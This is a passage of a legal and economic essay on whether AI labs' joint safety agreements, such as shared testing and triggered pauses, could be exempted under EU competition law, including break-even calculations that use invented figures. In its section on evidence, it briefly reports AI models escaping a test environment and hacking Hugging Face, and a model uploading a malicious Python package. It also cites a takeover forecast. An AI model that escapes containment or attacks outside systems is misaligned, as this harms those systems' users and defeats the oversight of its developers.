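A third description relies on the ordinary meaning of the Treaty's words "technical progress". Better ways to test a model, monitor an agent or stop it from hiding what it is doing are technical advances, regardless of whether competition law should pursue public goals. Even Odudu's reading should allow at least some methods that make a reliable model cheaper to build.

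*Matra Hachette* suggests that the advance need not be spectacular. Ford and Volkswagen's factory would be the first of a European carmaker to use an improved version of a production process that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had recommended. The car combined techniques that manufacturers had until then used only on separate models. The Court of First Instance accepted both the process and the car as technical progress, although Matra had dismissed the improvements as "cosmetic". On the same reasoning, if five labs each have one good test, a common set of all five could qualify.

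Agreement A fits best here, particularly if the labs share their methods as well as their results. Agreement B fits if the standard spreads good methods to labs that lack them, but much less well if it only records what all of them already do. Agreement C fits if the labs use the pause to do the repair work that Alaga and Schuett propose and share what they learn, because that produces a method. It doesn't fit if four of them just wait, because the agreement then only gains time.

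Agreement D again has the weakest case. A cap on computing power might push labs towards better methods, including safer ones, but only by limiting technical development, which Article 101(1) expressly mentions. *Metro*, *Remia* and Ford/Volkswagen do not support counting a slowdown as technical progress in itself, although supporters could reasonably argue that only slower, safer progress is real progress.

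Labs can claim more than one kind of efficiency, because the Commission accepts that a single agreement can produce several and that the Treaty's categories overlap. For agreement A, the labs would probably begin with methods and product quality, where the law is most settled, and then add the protection of outsiders. For agreement D, they could claim little besides the protection of outsiders.

### When the safety comes from making less

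Agreements C and D face a harder objection. The Commission does not count what companies save by producing less, because such savings come from "the mere exercise of market power" and give nobody anything better. A critic could argue that a pause works the same way, because the labs produce less and any safety gain is a by-product of the reduced output.

The objection is stronger when applied to products other than AI. If Europe's cigarette makers agreed to double their prices, fewer people would smoke and some would live longer. This cartel would pass the first condition if harm avoided through lower output counted as an efficiency gain, and so would cartels in alcohol, petrol and sugar. A rule against restricting output would then be weakest for the products people most want to restrict, and the companies selling them would collect the higher prices.

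The labs can reply that the Commission's rule excludes savings that the parties keep for themselves, and that avoided harm is not a saving. In a pause, the labs would normally expect to lose revenue, while the benefit would go to people who might otherwise have been attacked or infected. The rule excludes such cost cuts because they create no value, but preventing a pandemic does create value.

This reply is right about the wording, and the authorities' practice gives it some support. In the coal case, the Dutch authority counted the cleaner air even though all of it came from closing plants. Under the Commission's 2023 Guidelines, agreements that limit output cannot use the safe harbour, but the Commission requires an individual assessment of them and does not rule out counting their benefits.

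However, the labs could claim only the avoided harm as an efficiency gain. A joint pause would also save them the cost of the training runs they cancel, but the Commission excludes such savings. Nor would extra revenue count if the prices of existing models held up because nothing better had been released.

The labs cannot distinguish themselves from the cigarette makers by their good intentions, because the Commission does not judge efficiencies from the parties' own point of view. One answer is that the cigarette cartel may pass the first condition but would fail the others. Smokers would pay more without getting a better cigarette, and a tax would reduce smoking without giving the money to the manufacturers. The Dutch authority treated the coal producers in roughly this way. On this approach, the first condition excludes private gains, and whether an agreement is exempted depends mostly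 on the remaining conditions.

An authority that follows the narrow reading may be less receptive. It could say that the coal agreement would at least have changed how the country made its electricity, because cleaner plants would have replaced most of the old plants' output, whereas a pause doesn't replace the delayed models with new ones. The labs could answer that their customers would keep using older models that have already passed their tests, so the models in use would be safer on average. That is true, but customers could have kept using those models without the agreement.

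The better answer for agreement C is that the pause is supposed to end in a repair. The lab finds out why its model failed and releases a safer one, which is an improved product in the same sense as the tyre, so the benefit does not consist of reduced output. But buyers get the model six months late, whereas the tyre came to market three years early, and an authority must weigh that delay against the improvement.

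This answer works for the lab whose model failed and for any other lab that finds the same fault in its own model, but not for a lab whose model turns out to be fine. Pausing improves none of that lab's products and helps only by taking competitive pressure off the first lab. Because relieving that pressure is the main reason to coordinate, the labs would have to present the pause as one arrangement that makes careful repair possible, and hope that the authority does not assess each lab's pause separately. I think an authority could accept that argument under the first condition, particularly if the labs shared the results of the repair work.

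The objection mostly succeeds against agreement D. Under a fixed cap, the labs do not repair anything or develop a better product. The cap improves safety only by preventing them from building some models. The labs would therefore need an authority willing to treat avoided harm as a benefit in its own right, as the broad reading allows and the Dutch coal analysis suggests. They could improve their position by tying the cap to a joint programme of safety research and raising it as the research succeeds, which would make agreement D more like agreement C.

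## How can labs prove a benefit that is unlikely and has never been observed?

An authority that accepts a lower risk of catastrophe as an efficiency gain will still want proof that the agreement lowers that risk. The washing-machine makers could calculate their benefit from an energy label, but labs have no catastrophe rate to measure because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, and the agreement is meant to prevent one.

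### The standard of proof

Companies that claim the exemption must offer "convincing arguments and evidence". The phrase appears in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Protimonopolný úrad Slovenskej republiky v Slovenská sporiteľňa a.s* (2013). Three Slovak banks had agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech firm that competed with them in currency exchange. One bank argued that Akcenta had no Slovak licence, so excluding it protected healthy competition and promoted economic progress. The Court replied that the bank had addressed only one of the four conditions for exemption, and added that the banks should have complained to the authorities instead of removing Akcenta themselves.

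The word "convincing" leaves open how sure a judge has to be. The Court had said more about that in *GlaxoSmithKline* (2009). Glaxo charged Spanish wholesalers more for medicines they meant to export, and argued that the extra revenue would pay for research. The Commission refused an exemption, and a lower court annulled the refusal. On appeal, the Commission objected that the lower court had accepted gains that were merely probable.

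The Court of Justice sided with the lower court, in passages quoted in Chillin'Competition's *Tougher Article 81(1) EC, Laxer Article 81(3) EC?* (2009). An exemption that concerns the future requires only that an "appreciable objective advantage" be sufficiently likely. The Commission may ask whether it is more likely that the agreement will make such advantages possible or that it won't. Nicolas Petit, who wrote the post, reads this as a balance of probabilities, 51 to 49. He thought the Court had relaxed conditions that had been almost impossible to meet in practice.

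The Court was describing exemptions that the Commission granted for a set period, a system that ended in 2004. The test probably still applies, since a company that assesses its own agreement before signing also has to predict its effects. But a customer may sue two years later, when no disaster has occurred, and that could mean either that the pause worked or that the danger never existed. Because an exemption lasts only as long as the facts support it, labs would have to keep their evidence up to date.

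In its 2004 Guidelines, the Commission asks companies to substantiate four things about every efficiency they claim:

1. what kind of gain it is
2. how the agreement causes it
3. how likely and how large it is
4. how and when it will arrive

For agreement C, the triggered pause, the labs can answer the first and last points fairly easily. The gain is a repaired model, and it arrives when the pause ends. The causal link is harder to prove. The Commission normally wants a direct link, and its example of one that is too indirect is higher profits that a company might spend on research. Glaxo's argument had that form, so the courts may be a little more open to indirect links than the Commission. The labs would also have to prove that racing makes AI less safe, which Hua and Belfield thought the hardest part of the case. The rarity of a catastrophe creates separate problems for proving the gain's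 likelihood and size.

### Must the catastrophe itself be likely?

Whether labs can show that a benefit is "more likely than not" depends on how the benefit is defined. Suppose everyone agrees that releasing a faulty model carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, and that repairing it during a pause would reduce this to 1%. If the benefit is escaping a catastrophe, the labs fail to meet the standard, because there is a 99% chance that the pause makes no difference to what happens. They meet it if the benefit is the lower risk, which the pause is certain to deliver.

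A challenger would argue for the first, stricter answer. The Court spoke of an advantage "occurring", and preventing a catastrophe that would never have happened benefits nobody, while buyers lose out from the first day of the pause. The stricter view also has some fairness to it, because an authority that alleges restrictive effects has to show that they are likely. Under a looser standard, companies could justify a certain harm by pointing to a benefit that is unlikely to occur.

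The labs would cite the puncture-resistant tyre, which the Commission counts as a benefit even to drivers who would never have needed it. The example doesn't quite settle the matter, because the tyre is almost certain to save somebody. If ten million drivers each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal tyre collapse each year, a perfect tyre saves about a hundred lives a year, though nobody knows whose. A catastrophe is a single event that is unlikely to happen even without the pause, so the pause most likely saves no one. A judge could therefore consistently accept the tyre as a benefit and reject the pause.

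For each person protected, though, the two benefits are of the same kind. A driver who buys the tyre and an EU resident who benefits from a successful pause both get a slightly smaller chance of dying, and neither ever finds out whether it mattered. The stricter view would also, oddly, give no weight to a 49% chance of preventing millions of deaths but full weight to a 51% chance of a small price cut.

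The better view is that the labs must prove that the pause reduces the risk of a catastrophe, but not that a catastrophe is probable. No court has decided the point. The labs would still have a lot to prove, because the "more likely than not" test would require them to persuade a judge that the pause probably reduces that risk, and by enough to matter.

### How large a reduction would justify the pause?

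In the running example, the pause costs EU buyers €20 billion. To compare this with the benefit, suppose that the catastrophe would kill 1% of the EU's 450 million residents, and value each life at €3 million. The 1% and the €3 million are invented.

A value of this kind comes from what people will pay for a little more safety, and is not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay €30 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay €3 million to prevent, on average, one death.

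The catastrophe would kill 4.5 million people, a loss of €13.5 trillion. The pause breaks even when

reduction in probability × €13.5 trillion = €20 billion,

which gives a reduction of about 0.15 percentage points, or 1 chance in 675. For each resident, that means a cost of about €44 and a 1 in 67,500 smaller chance of dying. If the chance of catastrophe was 2%, a pause that brought it down to 1.85% would be just enough.

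The result moves in proportion to each input. The table changes one at a time:

| Change | Loss in a catastrophe | Reduction needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | €13.5 trillion | 0.15 |
| The catastrophe kills 10% of residents | €135 trillion | 0.015 |
| The catastrophe kills 0.01% (45,000 people) | €135 billion | 15 |
| Each life counts as €10 million | €45 trillion | 0.044 |
| Each life counts as €1 million | €4.5 trillion | 0.44 |
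| The pause costs €5 billion | €13.5 trillion | 0.037 |
| The pause costs €100 billion | €13.5 trillion | 0.74 |

The number of deaths matters most, because it is the input that people could plausibly dispute by a factor of a thousand. The pause almost certainly isn't worth €20 billion if the disaster it might prevent would kill 45,000 people, even though that would be among the worst disasters in the EU's history. The labs' case therefore depends on the possibility of disasters far larger than any on record.

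The table also leaves some assumptions unstated, including how risky the failed model was before the pause. If it carried only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, even a perfect repair would not justify the cost of the pause. At 1%, the pause would have to remove about 15% of that risk.

False alarms also raise the requirement. If nine out of ten failed tests reveal nothing dangerous, only one pause in ten matters, and that pause has to cut the probability by 1.5 percentage points to justify all ten.

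A pause may only postpone the danger, which would weaken the labs' case. Economists usually give later harm somewhat less weight, so a delay still has some value. At a discount rate of 3% a year, delaying the catastrophe by six months is worth about 1.5% of the loss, or €200 billion. The labs would then have to show that the catastrophe was about 10% likely before the pause. Agreement C therefore depends heavily on the repair.

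Finally, the €20 billion covers only what buyers lose in quality and price. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, delay would also lead to deaths. At €3 million per life, €20 billion corresponds to about 6,700 lives, roughly half the number of people who die in the EU on an ordinary day. If the pause delayed medical progress enough to cause that many deaths, its benefit would have to be twice as large to offset the harm.

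The calculation counts the benefit to every EU resident. It does not determine how much of that benefit the labs may claim under the second condition, which concerns the buyers.

### Why a judge might distrust the calculation

A judge who follows every step may still be unwilling to rely on the result. The labs win if the pause cuts the risk by 0.3 percentage points and lose if it cuts it by 0.05, but no experiment could distinguish the two, because observing the difference would take thousands of comparable pauses. In an ordinary case, if an expert gets a cost saving wrong by a factor of six, someone will probably discover the error.

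The method would also justify too many agreements. If the imagined catastrophe kills everyone in the EU, the loss rises to €1,350 trillion, and reducing its probability by 1 in 67,500 is enough to justify the pause. Hardly anyone can rule out a reduction that small. If a court accepted this reasoning, companies in biotechnology, chemicals or nuclear power could make similar arguments about competition in their own industries, and the worse the catastrophe they described, the less evidence they would need.

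The pause might also increase the risk of the same enormous loss, for example by giving a less careful developer the lead. An increase of 0.15 points would cancel the whole benefit, and ruling it out is about as hard as proving the benefit.

None of this justifies treating the probability as zero. People buy fire insurance, and governments make companies pay to prevent accidents that have never happened. A sensible judge would probably ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the size of the catastrophe, such as proof that the fault is real and that the pause helped to repair it. The labs' case would also be more convincing if it still held under much less favourable assumptions. If they need to show a 0.15-point reduction and their evidence supports no more than that, they should expect to lose, because they bear the burden of proof.

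### What evidence could labs offer?

#### Incidents

Labs could begin with what has already gone wrong. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions two cases. In one, AI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the other, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software.

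Incidents like these are good evidence that models can do harm nobody asked for, so a challenger could no longer call the danger imaginary. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Insurers can estimate large floods from small ones because they have long records of both, whereas labs have a short record of small incidents and none of large ones. A challenger would also argue that the companies contained the damage while still competing.

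So far the incidents haven't persuaded everyone with the power to act, either. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) favours aggressive pacing or a pause, and suggests lobbying the US government for one if there is an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face incident.

#### Evaluations

Agreement C has an advantage here because it begins with a failed test. The labs could show a judge what a particular model did, how often, and whether the repaired version still does it, so they wouldn't have to argue about AI in general.

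Existing tests can show that AI models have dangerous abilities. A comment published with the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) cites CyberGym and ExploitGym, which show that AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in real software. But for such an ability to cause harm, someone must also get access to the model, want to misuse it, and get past other defences.

Engineers who estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown split it into steps and estimate each one. Labs could do the same. Suppose, again with invented figures:

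- Without the pause, there is a 20% chance that the developer releases the model with the fault unrepaired. With the pause, the chance is 5%.
- If the fault reaches the public, there is a 10% chance that someone makes a serious attempt to exploit it.
- A serious attempt has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe.

The pause then cuts the probability of catastrophe by 15% × 10% × 10%, or 0.15 percentage points, exactly the break-even figure. The labs could support the first step with their release records and the test results before and after repair. Misuse logs would provide some evidence for the second. The third depends almost entirely on expert judgement, and if the true figure is 1% rather than 10%, the benefit falls to a tenth of the estimate. Splitting up the estimate lets the judge see which parts rest on data, though it doesn't make the estimate reliable.

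The best evidence might come from the agreement itself. After a first pause, the labs would know how long the repair took, how much the failure rate fell, and whether the other labs found the same fault. That evidence would make a second pause easier to defend than the first.

#### Expert opinion

Expert opinion can supply some of the missing evidence, and many experts are worried. *Pacing the Frontier* warns of a "real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories know the technology well, and some would lose money if development slowed. But they work for companies in the industry that would claim the exemption, and their statement gives no probability for the risk.

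In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. These estimates would help the labs' case, because if the risk is 5%, the pause needs to remove only about 3% of that risk.

They don't fit the case very well, though, because the researchers were asked about all future AI, over decades or longer, while agreement C concerns one model and those similar to it. A far more useful survey would ask how much a six-month pause would reduce the risk from a model that had failed a named test. Including people who doubt the danger would make it more useful still.

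Individual forecasts vary widely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that there are many sceptics. A court that heard one expert from each camp might conclude that the labs had not discharged their burden of proof.

#### Forecasting models

Forecasters have also tried to calculate what slowing down achieves. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

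The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, got a much smaller number. In its modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

A challenger would cite that estimate to the judge. If a six-week delay gains 2 or 3 days, a six-month pause would gain between 9 and 13 days at the same rate, at a cost to EU buyers of €20 billion.

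The labs would have a good answer, because Anthropic did something quite different from agreement C. It delayed one training run, continued its research, and had no promise from its rivals to do the same. Under agreement C, five labs would stop all work on the model that failed and on similar ones. Multiplying Anthropic's 2 or 3 days by five, or by the length of the pause, would not give the effect of that agreement.

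The estimate also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how safe they are by then. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what it should. If it succeeded, the risk fell even though the date hardly moved. The estimate is therefore weak evidence against a joint pause, but it does mean that labs can't use the length of a pause to measure its benefit. They would have to show what work stopped, what work continued, and what they did with the time.

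Other estimates are more encouraging. Amodei has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop further ones. Lifland projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The two results broadly agree, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Both delays are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would provide.

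The forecasts of such models can depend heavily on a single assumption, which bears on how far a judge should trust them. In a variant described by ronbodkin (2026) in *AI Takeoff*, AI that can do nearly all expert work arrives in February 2029. Changing one assumption, about how quickly AI gets better at judging whether a measured improvement has real value, moves the date to June 2027. That 20-month shift is several times longer than any of the delays the labs would be trying to prove. The effect of a pause may be less sensitive to the assumptions than the date itself, but the labs would need to show this by running the model under a wide range of them.

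Some of the experts the labs would be expected to cite would not help them much, either. Lifland wants more of a slowdown than Amodei does, but thinks it would have to last many years to make the risk very small. A challenger could quote him to show that a six-month slowdown is useless. The labs could reply that they only have to reduce the risk by enough to outweigh the agreement's harms, not make it very small.

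Agreement D, the fixed cap, would depend almost entirely on forecasts. No model has failed a test, so the labs have no fault to show a judge and no repair to measure. The cost also grows for as long as the cap holds back new models, and the labs have to keep predicting what those models would have done. Agreement A, shared testing, would depend on forecasts least. If it needed an exemption at all and cost buyers €20 million, reducing the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 675,000 would offset that cost. The labs could probably justify so small a cost by the faults they had found, without mentioning catastrophe.

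### Can labs rely on the precautionary principle?

Under the precautionary principle, EU institutions may act when scientific evidence points to a possible serious harm but doesn't establish how likely it is. The principle would help the labs if it applied to them, because uncertainty about the harm would no longer weaken their case.

The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002). In 1998 the Council banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to promote growth. It feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to humans. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin, challenged the ban. Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* that the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that first raised the concern, and wanted figures on how much resistance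 was being transferred.

The Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that the institutions did not need conclusive evidence and did not have to wait until people were harmed, because waiting would defeat the purpose of precaution. It also took into account that resistance is virtually irreversible. But it held that a preventive measure can't rest on "mere conjecture" and requires a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow. The Court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), explains that a risk entails some probability of harm and that authorities may not insist on zero risk.

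Labs may struggle to justify a pause under the precautionary principle because it is for public authorities to apply. The Court said that it is for the "competent public authority" to determine how much risk society should accept. Scientists can advise, but they don't make that choice because they have no political responsibility. A Council resolution on the principle, printed by Agence Europe, likewise says that it "concerns action by public authorities". Garnett and Parsons, in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, describe it as a basis for political action.

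Private companies are in a weaker position than the scientists because they answer to their owners. The judges left the Council broad discretion because it is politically accountable for its choices. *Slovenská sporiteľňa* suggests that the Court of Justice of the EU would not allow labs similar discretion, since the Court told the banks in that case that enforcing the law was a job for public authorities. Labs that jointly decided how much danger Europe should tolerate, and made their customers pay for that decision, would be taking on an even larger public task.

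The burden of proof also weighs against letting labs invoke the precautionary principle. The principle lets an authority act despite doubt, so allowing labs to rely on it would in effect reverse the burden they bear under Article 101(3).

*Pfizer* can still help the labs indirectly. If a challenger says that a harm nobody has observed is only speculation, the labs can reply that an EU court has accepted that a risk can be real before the harm appears. They can also use the case as a guide for their evidence. The Court wanted scientific advice to be excellent, independent and transparent, and the Council's resolution adds that an assessment should report minority opinions. A report on a failed model by outside scientists, including dissenters' reasons, would be much more convincing than one by the labs' own staff.

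The labs' position would improve most if a public authority made the precautionary judgement first. For example, the Commission, acting under the AI Act, might find after a proper assessment that models with a certain ability posed an unacceptable risk until their developers fixed them. The labs would then have to persuade a judge only that their agreement reduced the risk, not that the risk was too high.

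## Do consumers get a fair share when the benefit goes to everyone?

The break-even figure for agreement C, a cut of about 0.15 percentage points in the probability of catastrophe, is based on the safety of all 450 million EU residents. The second condition of Article 101(3) is narrower because it requires a fair share for consumers, and many of the people a pause might save have never bought anything from an AI lab.

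### Who the consumers are

The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines define consumers as all direct and indirect customers for the products an agreement covers, from wholesalers to private buyers. A person who uses neither a chatbot nor any software built on a frontier model is therefore not a consumer, even though an engineered virus could infect them as easily as it could infect a subscriber.

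It is unclear where the chain of indirect customers ends. If a bank uses a frontier model to detect fraud, its account holders might be consumers of the model. EU law on damages claims gives this some support, because it treats people who buy a product containing or derived from the original one as indirect purchasers. On that reading, nearly every EU resident could soon be a consumer of frontier AI. This would help the labs because more of the safety benefit would count, but they would also have to count any harm the pause caused the account holders.

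Under the rule of full compensation, the benefits to buyers must at least make up for the harm, but the rule applies to the buyers in the relevant market as a group. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), Spanish lenders had set up a shared register of borrowers' debts, and some applicants with poor records would pay more interest or get no loan. The Court of Justice held that this did not by itself rule out an exemption, because the condition concerns the effect on consumers as a whole. If a start-up went bankrupt while waiting for a better model, that alone would therefore not rule out an exemption for agreement C.

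In *Super League*, the Court of Justice of the European Union paid more attention to separate groups. Where a restriction by object affects several categories of users, the Court asks whether, and how far, each category benefits. In football these included clubs, players and television viewers. For agreement C they might be software developers, other business customers and private subscribers. Subscribers may hardly notice a six-month delay, while a developer whose product depends on the next model could lose most of a year's sales. The two judgments are compatible if every category must gain something, even though some of its members may lose. On that reading, the labs would need evidence about developers as well as subscribers.

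### When the benefit arises in another market

Sometimes an agreement harms people in one market and helps people in another. The leading judgment on such agreements is *MasterCard and Others v Commission* (2014), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. When a customer pays by card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the customer's bank. Mastercard set a default level for this fee for its member banks, and the Commission found that this default raised the charges shops paid. Mastercard and several banks objected that the General Court had ignored what cardholders gained from the fee.

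The Court accepted that cardholders' gains could count, even though the restriction was in the market for services to shops, because a card scheme needs both groups. But those gains alone could not justify the fee, because shops bore the harm. Shops also had to receive "appreciable objective advantages", particularly since they and cardholders were not substantially the same consumers, though the shops' advantages did not have to equal the cardholders' gains. The defence failed because the General Court had found no proof that shops gained anything from the fee.

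A safety agreement therefore cannot be justified solely by protecting people who buy nothing from the labs. But the Court also said that if shops had gained an appreciable but insufficient benefit, the advantages to both groups together could have justified the fee. Labs could argue that once their buyers receive an appreciable part of the safety benefit, the protection of everyone else can make up the rest. The break-even figure would then stay at 0.15 points.

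That argument goes further than the judgment. Cardholders were customers of the same card scheme, while the pensioner is not a customer of anyone in the AI market. The Commission also reads *MasterCard* more cautiously, citing it for the rule that benefits in a separate market count if the consumers who gain are substantially the same as those who lose.

### Three kinds of benefit

The Commission distinguishes three kinds of consumer benefit in the sustainability chapter of its 2023 guidelines. Labs could rely on these categories, as they could on the Commission's examples of efficiency gains, whether or not AI safety counts as sustainability.

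#### Use value

Use value is what buyers gain by using the product. The European Commission gives the example of vegetables that taste better or are healthier because farmers used organic fertiliser. A lower price also counts, for instance when manufacturers save on transport by selling detergent in concentrated form.

For AI, use value mostly means reliability. Suppose that 40% of EU residents, or 180 million people, buy frontier AI. The €20 billion cost of the pause would be about €111 per buyer. If each buyer valued the repaired model's reliability at €20, use value would cover €3.6 billion of the cost, less than a fifth.

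Under agreement A, use value alone could be enough, because a cost of €20 million comes to only about 11 cents per buyer. Agreement B, the common release standard, could also pass this way if testing delayed models only briefly. Agreement D, the fixed cap, gives buyers almost no use value.

#### Non-use value

People sometimes pay more for a product because it does less harm to others. The Commission mentions washing liquid that pollutes water less and furniture made from sustainably grown wood. Buyers value what the purchase does for other people, and this counts as a benefit to them even though the furniture itself is no better. The 68 cents a kilo that Dutch shoppers would pay for better chicken welfare largely reflected this kind of benefit.

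Non-use value could bring the pensioner's safety into the calculation, but only up to the amount the labs' customers would pay to protect him. Surveys are the usual way to measure this. What people say can differ from what they buy, as it did with Dutch chicken, so the Commission wants surveys to give proper context and account for social norms, habits, what consumers know, and what they expect others to do.

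A survey about catastrophe would be especially hard to design. In a well-known American study from the early 1990s, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and only slightly more to save 200,000. If respondents barely distinguish between thousands of birds and hundreds of thousands, a judge won't learn much from their answers about reducing their chance of death by 1 in 67,500.

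The Commission also tells companies not to project their own preferences onto consumers. Labs risk doing this because many of their employees worry about catastrophe far more than a customer who uses a chatbot to write emails does. The four subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* may not be typical, but a challenger would certainly cite them.

#### Collective benefits

Some benefits reach people whether or not buyers value them. Drivers may refuse to pay more for cleaner fuel because one driver's choice hardly changes the air, but they all breathe cleaner air if every fuel company switches. The Commission calls this a collective benefit and counts the part that goes to the drivers.

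A lower risk of catastrophe is a benefit of the same kind. A subscriber gets almost no protection by choosing a careful lab if a careless one can still cause a pandemic. To rely on a collective benefit, companies must do four things:

1. Describe the benefit clearly and show that it has occurred or is likely to occur. The labs would use the evidence about the failed model and its repair.
2. Define who benefits. For a pandemic this is everyone in the EU. For an attack on one country's power grid, it may be only the people who live there.
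3. Show that the buyers substantially overlap with the people who benefit, or form part of that group.
4. Show that the buyers' part of the benefit outweighs the harm they suffer. They may add use value and non-use value to it.

Many environmental agreements fail the third requirement. If clothing companies switch to sustainable cotton, land and water improve where the cotton grows, usually far from the people who buy the clothes. The Commission would count that improvement only to the extent that buyers were willing to pay for it. AI labs are in a much better position, since nearly every EU buyer of a frontier model is also a potential victim of a catastrophe. But the Commission also says that buyers and beneficiaries are less likely to overlap substantially when a benefit is spread across a large part of society. The labs can answer that the requirement is met because all their EU buyers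 are in the protected group, even though most people in that group buy nothing from them.

Collective benefits often require an agreement that covers much of the market. If only two of ten washing-machine makers dropped their most polluting models, customers could buy similar machines from the other eight. Labs with 90% of revenue would meet this requirement more easily, but such wide coverage also increases the harm to competition.

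The Commission particularly values reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations. If no data exist for a calculation, it will consider other evidence that shows a clear and more than marginal benefit to buyers. A national court might be less flexible, because in *Super League* the Court of Justice of the European Union required the efficiency gains to be "quantifiable". Labs sued by a customer would be unwise to rely on a description of the danger without numbers.

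### What changes when only buyers count

The total loss in the imagined catastrophe is €13.5 trillion. If 40% of residents are buyers and they face the same danger as everyone else, their part of the loss is €5.4 trillion. The pause then breaks even for them when

reduction in probability × €5.4 trillion = €20 billion,

which gives about 0.37 percentage points, or 1 chance in 270. For one buyer, the catastrophe carries a 1% chance of death, which is worth €30,000 at €3 million per life. The pause costs that buyer €111, and €111 divided by €30,000 is again 0.37%.

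If the failed model carried a 2% risk of catastrophe, the pause would now have to remove about 19% of that risk, up from about 7%. The results for different reductions are:

| Cut in probability (percentage points) | Benefit to all residents | Part that reaches buyers | Buyers' gain or loss after the €20 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | €20 billion | €8 billion | Loss of €12 billion |
| 0.25 | €34 billion | €13.5 billion | Loss of €6.5 billion |
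| 0.37 | €50 billion | €20 billion | About even |
| 0.50 | €67.5 billion | €27 billion | Gain of €7 billion |

Between 0.15 and 0.37 points, the pause benefits the EU's residents as a whole but leaves buyers worse off. In that range, an authority that required full compensation would refuse the exemption unless the labs could show other benefits to buyers.

Benefits to individual buyers could sometimes make up the shortfall. At 0.25 points, buyers are €6.5 billion short, which is about €36 each, or €6 a month for the length of the pause. If each buyer valued the repaired model's reliability at €20 and would pay another €20 to protect other people, these two benefits and the collective benefit would together just cover the cost. The labs would have to avoid double counting, because a customer who offers €20 for a safer model may be thinking partly of their own survival, which is already included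 in the collective benefit.

The assumption that buyers are 40% of residents is as uncertain as the other invented figures. With the total cost still at €20 billion, the requirement would fall to about 0.19 points if buyers were 80% of residents and rise to about 1.5 points if they were 10%. This adjustment hardly matters in the Commission's invented washing-machine case, because buyers there make up the overwhelming majority of the population.

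The example also treats every buyer as a person whose life could be saved, but many of the labs' customers are companies. If a software firm loses €1 million because of the pause, it isn't clear whose safety the labs may set against that loss. One answer is the safety of the firm's own customers, since the Commission counts indirect customers as consumers and the firm may pass some of its loss on to them. If it passes nothing on, the labs would have to show that the firm itself gains, for example because a catastrophe would also destroy its business.

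### People abroad, future people and free users

#### Benefits outside the EU

A pandemic would spread beyond the EU. The EU has about 1 in 18 of the world's people, so if a pause protected everyone equally, about 17 in 18 of the people it protected would live elsewhere. Following the cotton example, their safety would count only if EU buyers were willing to pay for it.

This matters less than it seems, because a pause by the leading labs would also delay models for customers in Brazil and India, and the €20 billion leaves out that cost too. Labs might argue that the market for frontier models is worldwide, so customers abroad are consumers in it. Even if they were right, it is doubtful that a court would weigh those customers' safety under an article that protects competition within the EU's internal market.

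#### Future people

The Commission accepts future benefits to the extent that they will reach consumers in the relevant market. It mentions future generations only when discussing non-use value, because today's buyers might pay more for a product that benefits them. On some ethical views, the worst thing about human extinction is the loss of everyone who would have lived later. Article 101(3) gives those people no weight of their own. Labs could ask parents what they would pay for their grandchildren's safety, but the answers would measure the parents' concern, which may be a very small part of what is at stake.

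#### Delayed benefits

A delay between cost and benefit does not rule out an exemption. But the longer buyers wait, the larger the benefit must be, and companies must discount its future value. Discounting makes little difference over the six months of agreement C. But if the benefit arrived ten years after the cost, a discount rate of 3% a year would raise the break-even cut from 0.37 to about 0.50 points.

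Agreement D has more trouble with this. A cap might harm buyers from its first year to prevent a disaster in its tenth. By then, some of the buyers it harmed would have stopped using AI or died, and the labs would have to explain why a benefit to later buyers compensates the earlier ones.

#### Users who pay nothing

The many people who use frontier models without a subscription probably count as consumers. The French text of the Treaty uses the word *utilisateurs* (users), as did the Court of Justice in *Super League*. The Commission accepts in its 2024 notice on market definition that companies can compete on quality when the price is zero, so a free user whose chatbot stops improving suffers a recognisable harm.

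Counting free users as consumers would usually help the labs, because each one adds as much to the protected group as a subscriber does but loses less from a delay. Suppose another 120 million residents use only free versions, and a six-month delay costs each of them €20. The total cost rises to €22.4 billion, but two-thirds of residents are now consumers, so the break-even cut falls from 0.37 to about 0.25 points.

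If an authority placed free and paid versions in separate markets, the labs could cite *MasterCard*. Free users would then resemble the cardholders in that case, whose gains could count only if the people harmed also gained.

### More generous rules in the Netherlands and Austria

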